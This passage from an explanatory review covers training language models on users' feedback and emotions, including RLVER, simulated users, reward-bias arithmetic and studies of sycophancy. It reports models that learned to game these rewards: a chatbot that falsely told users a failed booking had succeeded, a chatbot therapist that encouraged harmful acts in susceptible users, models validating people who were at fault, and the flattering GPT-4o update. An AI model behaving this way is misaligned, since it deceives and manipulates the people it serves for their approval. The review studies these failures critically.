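Liu, Zhang and Choi also tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model use the complaints to rewrite the answers that users had complained about, then trained on the rewritten answers. This helped on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones from real users.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such tests underestimate how useful feedback is because models judge the rewritten answers. In their experiment with real chats, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% when given only the original request and answer. For the much smaller Qwen3 8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. But when only the answer written with the feedback solved the problem, a model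 judge preferred that answer in just 34% of cases for Gemini's answers and 54% for Qwen's.

The results on real chats are less certain than they look, because the researchers also used a model to rate whether each answer had resolved the complaint, and its ratings agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). In a second experiment, the researchers inserted errors into answers, so they knew what a correct answer needed to fix. Agreement was strong in this experiment (0.81), and feedback still raised Gemini's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and Qwen's from 42.7% to 77.9%. The evidence that feedback contains useful information therefore comes mainly from artificial errors. The judge failed on these errors too, picking the corrected answer in only 54.6% of the decisive cases for Gemini.

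A user's complaint does not always show what other users want. A model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints in real chats should apply to everyone who asks the same question. One user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. The complaint is clear and sincere, but a developer who used it to train a model for everyone would be applying one user's dietary preference to all users.

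### Models that expect users to be satisfied

A model can also predict whether a user will like an answer without any information about the user's reaction. Hong, Zeng and colleagues tested this with 2,000 answers from the Chinese assistant, half of which had received positive feedback and half negative. Models received the conversation up to and including the answer, but not what the user did next. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's figures, gives the share of answers that each model predicted users would like, which should have been 50%.

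| Model | Correct on liked answers | Correct on disliked answers | Expected users to like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | 61.5% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 65.1% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 49.3% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.7% | 11.6% | 94% |
| Model trained on real feedback | 82.1% | 72.4% | 55% |

All 26 general-purpose models in the study leaned towards judging people satisfied with answers. The researchers suspect that models recognise factual errors more easily than long-winded or insensitive answers. Part of the bias may be reasonable, because if most everyday answers satisfy people, a model not told that half the test answers failed should overestimate satisfaction. But that would hardly justify missing almost nine in ten disliked answers, as DeepSeek V3 did.

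In terms of Bayes' rule, this is an error in the starting probability. It does less lasting harm than misunderstanding "fine", because evidence gradually outweighs a bad starting point as long as the model interprets the evidence correctly. Suppose a model starts with a 36% probability of dislike when it should start with 50%, but knows the correct probabilities for "fine". After three independent replies of "fine", it reaches 90%, close to the correct 94%.

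*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a way to train a model to interpret user behavior when predicting satisfaction with AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The method finds the signals whose misinterpretation could change the prediction and rewards the model for interpreting them correctly. But the interpretations treated as correct come from a consensus vote, so an error shared by most voters would remain.

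Training on users' own feedback avoids that problem and produced the most balanced model in the table. Only one of the prompts that Hong, Zeng and colleagues tried helped consistently. In it, they asked the model to work out what kind of user it had before judging the answer, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

A model can apply the same idea to "fine" by allowing that people use the word differently. Suppose it considers it equally likely that this user says "fine" with the true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 or with the 0.3 and 0.4 it had assumed. After three replies of "fine", it puts the probability of dislike at 68%. This is well below the 94% that the true probabilities give, but it correctly favors dislike, whereas the model that used only the assumed probabilities had fallen to 30%. If the user then says outright that they hated the last plan they called "fine",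 the model also gets evidence about how to interpret the next "fine".

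## What happens when emotional cues become a training reward?

An *emotion reward* is a training reward that depends on the emotion a model attributes to the user. Replies that seem to leave people feeling better get a higher reward, so training makes those replies more likely. A chatbot that misreads a user's "fine" gives that user a bad plan, but if developers train the chatbot on such readings, the mistake can change how it answers everyone.

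Training takes thousands of conversations, and asking real people how they felt after each one would be slow. Developers therefore often use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays a person and reports that person's supposed feelings.

### How RLVER turns a simulated feeling into a reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B this way. The name stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". Its simulated users come from SAGE, a test of models' social skills that Zhang, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025). Training works as follows:

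1. A language model writes a profile of an invented person, with a persona, a situation and a hidden intention. The profile also lists what kinds of reply would please or upset this person.
2. The simulated user opens the conversation without revealing the hidden intention, and the model in training replies.
3. The simulator considers what the reply was meant to convey, whether it suits the hidden intention and how the person would feel about it. It then moves an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, up or down by at most 10 points.
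4. The simulator writes the person's next message in a tone that fits the new score. The conversation continues for at most ten turns, but the person leaves early if the score reaches 100 or falls very low.
5. The final score divided by 100 is the reward for the whole conversation.

Suppose the profile describes someone like Owen, whose friend Nadia came two hours late to his birthday dinner, and his hidden intention is to hear that he did nothing wrong. His score starts at 50. It might drop to 44 if the model asks whether he gave Nadia the right time, or rise to 57 if the model calls her behaviour inexcusable. If the score is 80 when the conversation ends, the model receives a reward of 0.8.

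The 500 training profiles are spread roughly evenly across eight hidden intentions. Besides the 66 people who want to hear that they are not at fault, 57 want praise for what they did, and 184 want advice or an analysis of what happened.

### Large gains in support, smaller ones in chat

Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on the Sentient Benchmark, which consists of 100 new profiles with the same eight intentions. They also tested it on casual conversations, which it had not been trained on. The table shows the average final emotion score for the best of the trained versions, which reasoned before each reply, and for a leading model of the time.

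| | Before training | After training | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 13.3 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| Casual chat | 37.8 | 62.1 | 83.3 |

Training reduced the share of emotional support conversations that ended with a score below 10 from 76% to 9%. Scores rose by 66 points in support and 24 in casual chat. The model started with a higher score in chat, so it had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because training closed 76% of the gap to a perfect score in support and 39% in chat. The model's results in mathematics hardly changed.

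The trained model offered much more praise and deep empathy, but advice and analysis stayed rare, even though more than a third of the training profiles call for one or the other. Wang and colleagues interpret the change as authentic empathy and note that the model did not raise its score just by writing longer replies. But a model can also game a score through flattery, even in short replies. The model's standing instructions also gave it the goal of improving its friend's mood or bringing the two of them closer.

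### What "verifiable" means here

In mathematics, a reward is verifiable because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores verifiable because the simulator derives them deterministically, through fixed reasoning steps that anyone can read. That makes the scores reproducible, but reproducible scores can still be wrong, like those of Reader B, who scored every message two points too angry.

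The profile specifies the invented person's hidden intention but not how that person would react to a particular reply. The simulator has to infer the reaction, much as a reader infers what a character would feel in a scene the author never wrote. A different model, or the same model with different instructions, might infer a different reaction. Wang and colleagues built a stricter simulator and gave both versions the same conversations and replies. The replies raised the emotion score in 52.4% of cases with the standard simulator and 33.1% with the stricter one. Their best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when the stricter simulator played the test users. The method does not establish which simulator is closer to real people.

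By contrast, *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because no reply is uniquely correct.

Another problem is that DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing by default. If its simulated users respond too favorably to a certain kind of reply, the trained model will learn to give that reply and will then score well on the test for doing so.

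Zhang, Ma and colleagues offer four pieces of evidence that SAGE's scores are valid:

- The emotion scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess the relationship between a counsellor and a client. No client filled it in. DeepSeek-V3 completed it by reading the simulated user's inner thoughts, which DeepSeek-V3 had also written.
- The scores correlated at 0.79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally close the conversations were. DeepSeek-V3 gave these ratings as well.
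- Four different simulators ranked ten chatbots similarly, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. A ranking can't reveal an error that all four share. None of these chatbots had trained against the simulators either, and a score that ranks ordinary models sensibly may stop doing so once a model has learned to maximise it.
- Four people read 100 conversations, with the same information about the user that the simulator had, and judged whether the user's emotion should go up or down. The simulator agreed with each of them 85.3% of the time on average.

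The last of the four tests is the best because it involves human judges. These judges agreed with one another only 78.5% of the time, so the simulator does about as well as could be expected by this standard. But they were interpreting an invented person from the outside, and they judged only the direction of each change, while the reward also depends on its size.

### How simulated users compare with real ones

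*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 tasks with an AI agent. The study covered practical tasks, not emotional support. The simulators were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones.

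*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used 909 mathematics tutoring and document writing conversations that real users had rated afterwards. Simulators trained for the task matched these ratings better than simulators that had only received instructions. RLVER's simulator only receives instructions, so the result suggests that training it on real feedback would improve it. However, the ratings measured how users judged a tutor or writing assistant, not how someone felt after being told they were partly to blame for a quarrel.

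Neither study compares a simulator's emotion scores with the feelings that real users report after each reply. Outside readings of the emotions in social media posts and customer-service chats differ from the writers' self-reports, so a simulator's scores would probably differ from users' reports too, but it is unknown by how much.

### Rewarding improvement instead of happiness

A final emotion score reflects the user's starting mood as well as the reply. Someone who arrives cheerful may leave cheerful after a bad answer. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, deal with this by comparing alternative replies to the same message. Their system, LUSTER, helps users complete practical tasks. At each turn it produces several possible replies, and a simulated user reacts to each with one of seven emotions, such as satisfied, neutral,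 dissatisfied or abusive. The researchers convert the reaction to a value v of +1, 0 or −1 and calculate the *emotion advantage*:

advantage = (v − mean of v) / standard deviation of v

Suppose a customer is angry about a lost booking. Three of four replies leave the customer dissatisfied (−1), and one brings them to neutral (0). Subtracting the mean (−0.75) from each score and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives the three poor replies −0.58 and the good one +1.73. The good reply earns a high reward even though it only brought the customer to neutral.

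The method also removes any error that affects all replies equally. If the simulator rated each of these reactions one step too positive, the values would be 0, 0, 0 and +1, and the advantages would be the same. But the method doesn't remove an error that affects only one reply. If all four replies were equally bad and the simulator wrongly rated one reaction as neutral, that reply would still receive the full advantage of +1.73.

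LUSTER also gets a reward for completing the user's task, which limits how much reward it can earn by being pleasant without being useful. In evaluations that included people, Feng and colleagues found that the emotional signal improved both task success and users' sentiment overall, but had mixed effects on how accurately the system expressed information. Success is harder to check in a conversation about a friendship than in a booking, and no comparable second reward is available for such conversations.

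Two later methods reward individual replies in longer emotional conversations. *MICA* (2026) rewards the change in a simulated user's state, because a reward for the state itself can overrate a poor reply to someone who already feels fine. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply that makes the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. Both methods identify more precisely which reply helped, provided that the simulator's estimate of the user's state is accurate.

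### Echo-N1 and the case against asking

Basing the reward on what users say they feel or want could avoid misreadings. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), who build AI companions, argue against this in *Echo-N1* because they think people often don't know what kind of empathy they need. For example, a user may say they like enthusiastic replies but prefer calm, practical ones during a stressful week.

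Echo-N1 therefore infers the need from the recent conversation. Its reward model builds a profile of the user, then compares a new reply with a reference reply of middling quality. The reward is 1 if the new reply suits the profile better and 0 otherwise. A second reward encourages replies that sound human.

The example of the stressful week is convincing mainly against questionnaires that ask for general preferences. Someone who writes "please just help me make a plan" in the middle of that week is also giving a self-report, and a good one. If a system is allowed to overrule what users say they need, its developers lose the most direct way to discover that it has misread them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues do include some human checking, since the annotators responsible for the training conversations verified the inferred needs. If those annotators had also played the users, their checks may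 have brought back some self-report.

They also found that leading general-purpose models were easy to fool when used to judge whether replies sounded human. The reward kept rising while the replies became strange, so they trained their own judge. They criticise SAGE for using one model both to play the user and to score the conversation. In their own test, the model that plays the user isn't given the scoring criteria.

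### How a biased reward changes behaviour

A simple calculation shows which errors in a reward matter. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, so that training doesn't damage its other abilities. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives reply y to prompt x, and r(x, y) the reward for that reply. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises:

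average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the same measure of difference between two sets of probabilities that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used for models of human behaviour, and β now stands for the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, the whole expression can be rewritten as:

−β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This is largest when π is proportional to the bottom of the fraction, so the best policy is:

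π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Now suppose the measured reward contains a bias b, so that training uses r + b instead of r. The result is:

π_biased(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) exp(b(x, y)/β)

If b is the same for every reply to a prompt, the last factor cancels when the probabilities are normalised. A simulator that overestimates everyone's happiness by 10 points would therefore do no harm. If b raises the reward for only some replies, it multiplies their odds against the others by exp(b/β). With a bias of 0.1, or 10 points on RLVER's emotion scale, and a β of 0.05, the factor is e², or about 7.4. A flattering reply that should have a 10% probability would instead have a 45% probability. More training conversations would average out random errors in the reward but leave this factor unchanged.

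In the study by Sun, Gross and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to detect anger in 44% of the writers who reported it. In a hypothetical example, a developer uses a model with this miss rate to train a customer-service chatbot, and the reward is the share of users who don't seem angry to that model. The chatbot can give a helpful reply, which leaves 10% of users angry, or a soothing reply that solves nothing and leaves 40% angry. The original chatbot gives each reply half the time, and β is 0.05.

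| Anger missed after the helpful / soothing reply | Measured rewards | Probability of the helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 0.900 / 0.600 | 99.8% |
| 44% / 44% | 0.944 / 0.776 | 96.6% |
| 44% / 90% | 0.944 / 0.960 | 42% |

Whether the reader's errors depend on the reply matters more than how large they are. If the reader misses 44% of anger regardless of the reply, the soothing reply looks better than it is, but the chatbot still learns to be helpful. The last row assumes that people tend to answer a soothing reply politely, so the reader misses nearly all their anger. The chatbot then gives the soothing reply more often than the helpful one. The 90% figure is invented, but the same mechanism makes polite thanks hard to interpret.

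The calculation is idealised because it assumes that training finds the best possible policy. Real training stops earlier and explores only replies the model already gives occasionally. The calculation also assumes that the penalty is the only restraint and that the reader in the example never sees anger that isn't there.

### When the reading is right and the goal is wrong

An emotion reward can do harm even when the emotion is read correctly. Suppose a chatbot tells Owen that Nadia's lateness was unforgivable, and he feels better. It would be accurate to record that he is relieved. But if Nadia was late because he gave her the wrong time, he may lose a friend by following the chatbot's advice.

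Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied this kind of harm in RLVER's environment. They count 24.6% of RLVER's profiles as people who want validation, which matches the 66 who want to hear that they are not at fault plus the 57 who want praise. They trained the same Qwen model with 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of such users, keeping the rest of the training unchanged. Then they gave the trained models 1,000 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit readers had judged half of these people to be at fault.

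Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seekers left this figure at 34% to 36%. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three or four points, depending on which of two models judged the replies.

The trained models could still tell the two groups of posters apart, but they sided with both groups more often. Signal-detection theory separates this greater readiness to agree from the ability to distinguish the groups. Before training, the model sided with 61% of the blameless posters and 34% of the others. If it sides with 47% of the others after training, it must side with about 73% of the blameless posters to distinguish the groups equally well. With RLVER's usual mix of users, the trained models sided with between 67% and 78% of the blameless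 posters, and their ability to distinguish the groups did not decline.

Asking for honesty made little difference. When at-fault posters asked to be told directly if they were in the wrong, training still raised the rate of agreement by 11 points, compared with 13 without the request. The likely reason is that a simulated user's opening message reveals little about the user's hidden intention. A model that can't distinguish users who want validation from those who don't can earn the reward by validating everyone.

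However, agreeing with users doesn't always please them. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes a simulated user who complains angrily about a conflict but mainly wants recognition for creative work. The RLVER model endorsed the hostile account, and the user's emotion score fell to 10. The untrained model's generic advice left it at 45, and the paper's own model, which recognised the work, raised it to 98. This is a single case, selected for a paper that proposes a rival method, but it is what we would expect from a model that has learned to agree too readily.

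Zhang, Xie and colleagues also replaced the emotion score with another model's rating of the whole conversation. This rater was not told what the user wanted, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. The effect was somewhat smaller but remained, presumably because the conversation still included replies in which users sounded pleased. The incentive therefore persists without an explicit emotion score, as long as the reward still depends on users' reactions.

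The formula above greatly overstates the effect. The researchers used a penalty of 0.01, so if agreement earned 0.1 more reward, the best policy would multiply the odds of agreement by about 22,000. The actual change after 100 training steps was measured in percentage points. The penalty is not exactly comparable, because the training method also rescales rewards, but the model was clearly far from the best policy.

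The experiment shows that the mix of simulated users caused the change, at least for this one small model. It doesn't show how many real users want validation. Reddit's verdict is also a consensus of strangers who have heard only one side, so some of the "at-fault" posters may have deserved support. Models released by other teams give weaker evidence of the same problem. Five of the six the researchers could use, including all three RLVER models, sided more often than their original versions with at-fault posters who asked for honesty. The researchers had registered a prediction for two of the six, and it came true for only one.

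### Earlier training on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model can learn to please users at their expense. They trained Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users. In one scenario, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and its booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, and they approved because they believed it.

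In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving the others sensible advice. Whether a model lowers its standards for everyone or targets a few people probably depends on what information it has about them. Williams and colleagues included signs of a user's gullibility or independence in the conversation. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues stated users' goals during training, their model also began to treat users differently. It sided with at least 96% of people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with people who had other goals.

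Both groups report that standard tests largely missed the change. A test of sycophancy that asks factual questions may not detect a model that tells people they behaved well, and an average over all users can hide what happens to 2% of them. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in safety training and using other models to filter out harmful conversations. Each helped in some scenarios, but filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

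### Warmer models and false beliefs

A model can become less accurate even if nobody rewards it for pleasing users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked them questions with known answers about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

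| Question | Extra errors from warmth training |
|---|---|
| No personal context | 7.4 points |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 points |
| User states a false belief | 11 points |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat. Neither model misreads the user's sadness, since the user states it outright. The warm model's error is to put comfort ahead of the correct answer.

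Three of the models were also trained on replies rewritten in a cold style, and these versions did about as well as the originals or better, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models also kept most of their general knowledge and mathematical ability. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so models learn from human text that warmth and agreement go together.

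The experiment used imitation rather than an emotion reward, and all five models date from 2024, so it is only indirect evidence about current systems trained on users' feelings. A reply can also be both warm and honest. Zhang, Xie and colleagues had people label replies to the Reddit posts and found 52 that were warm but still named the poster's fault. Developers who train on users' feelings could reward replies like these, if they can recognise them.

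### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI conceded that trying to be supportive can have "unintended side effects".

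OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this case how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed, and a thumbs-up is not an emotion label. But real users were rating the replies themselves, so neither a better simulator nor more accurate emotion recognition would have prevented the problem. Self-reports can correct errors in a reward based on how people seem to feel, but if people like being flattered, training on accurate reports of their pleasure will reward flattery.

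OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. The automated test results looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. It later said this decision was wrong.
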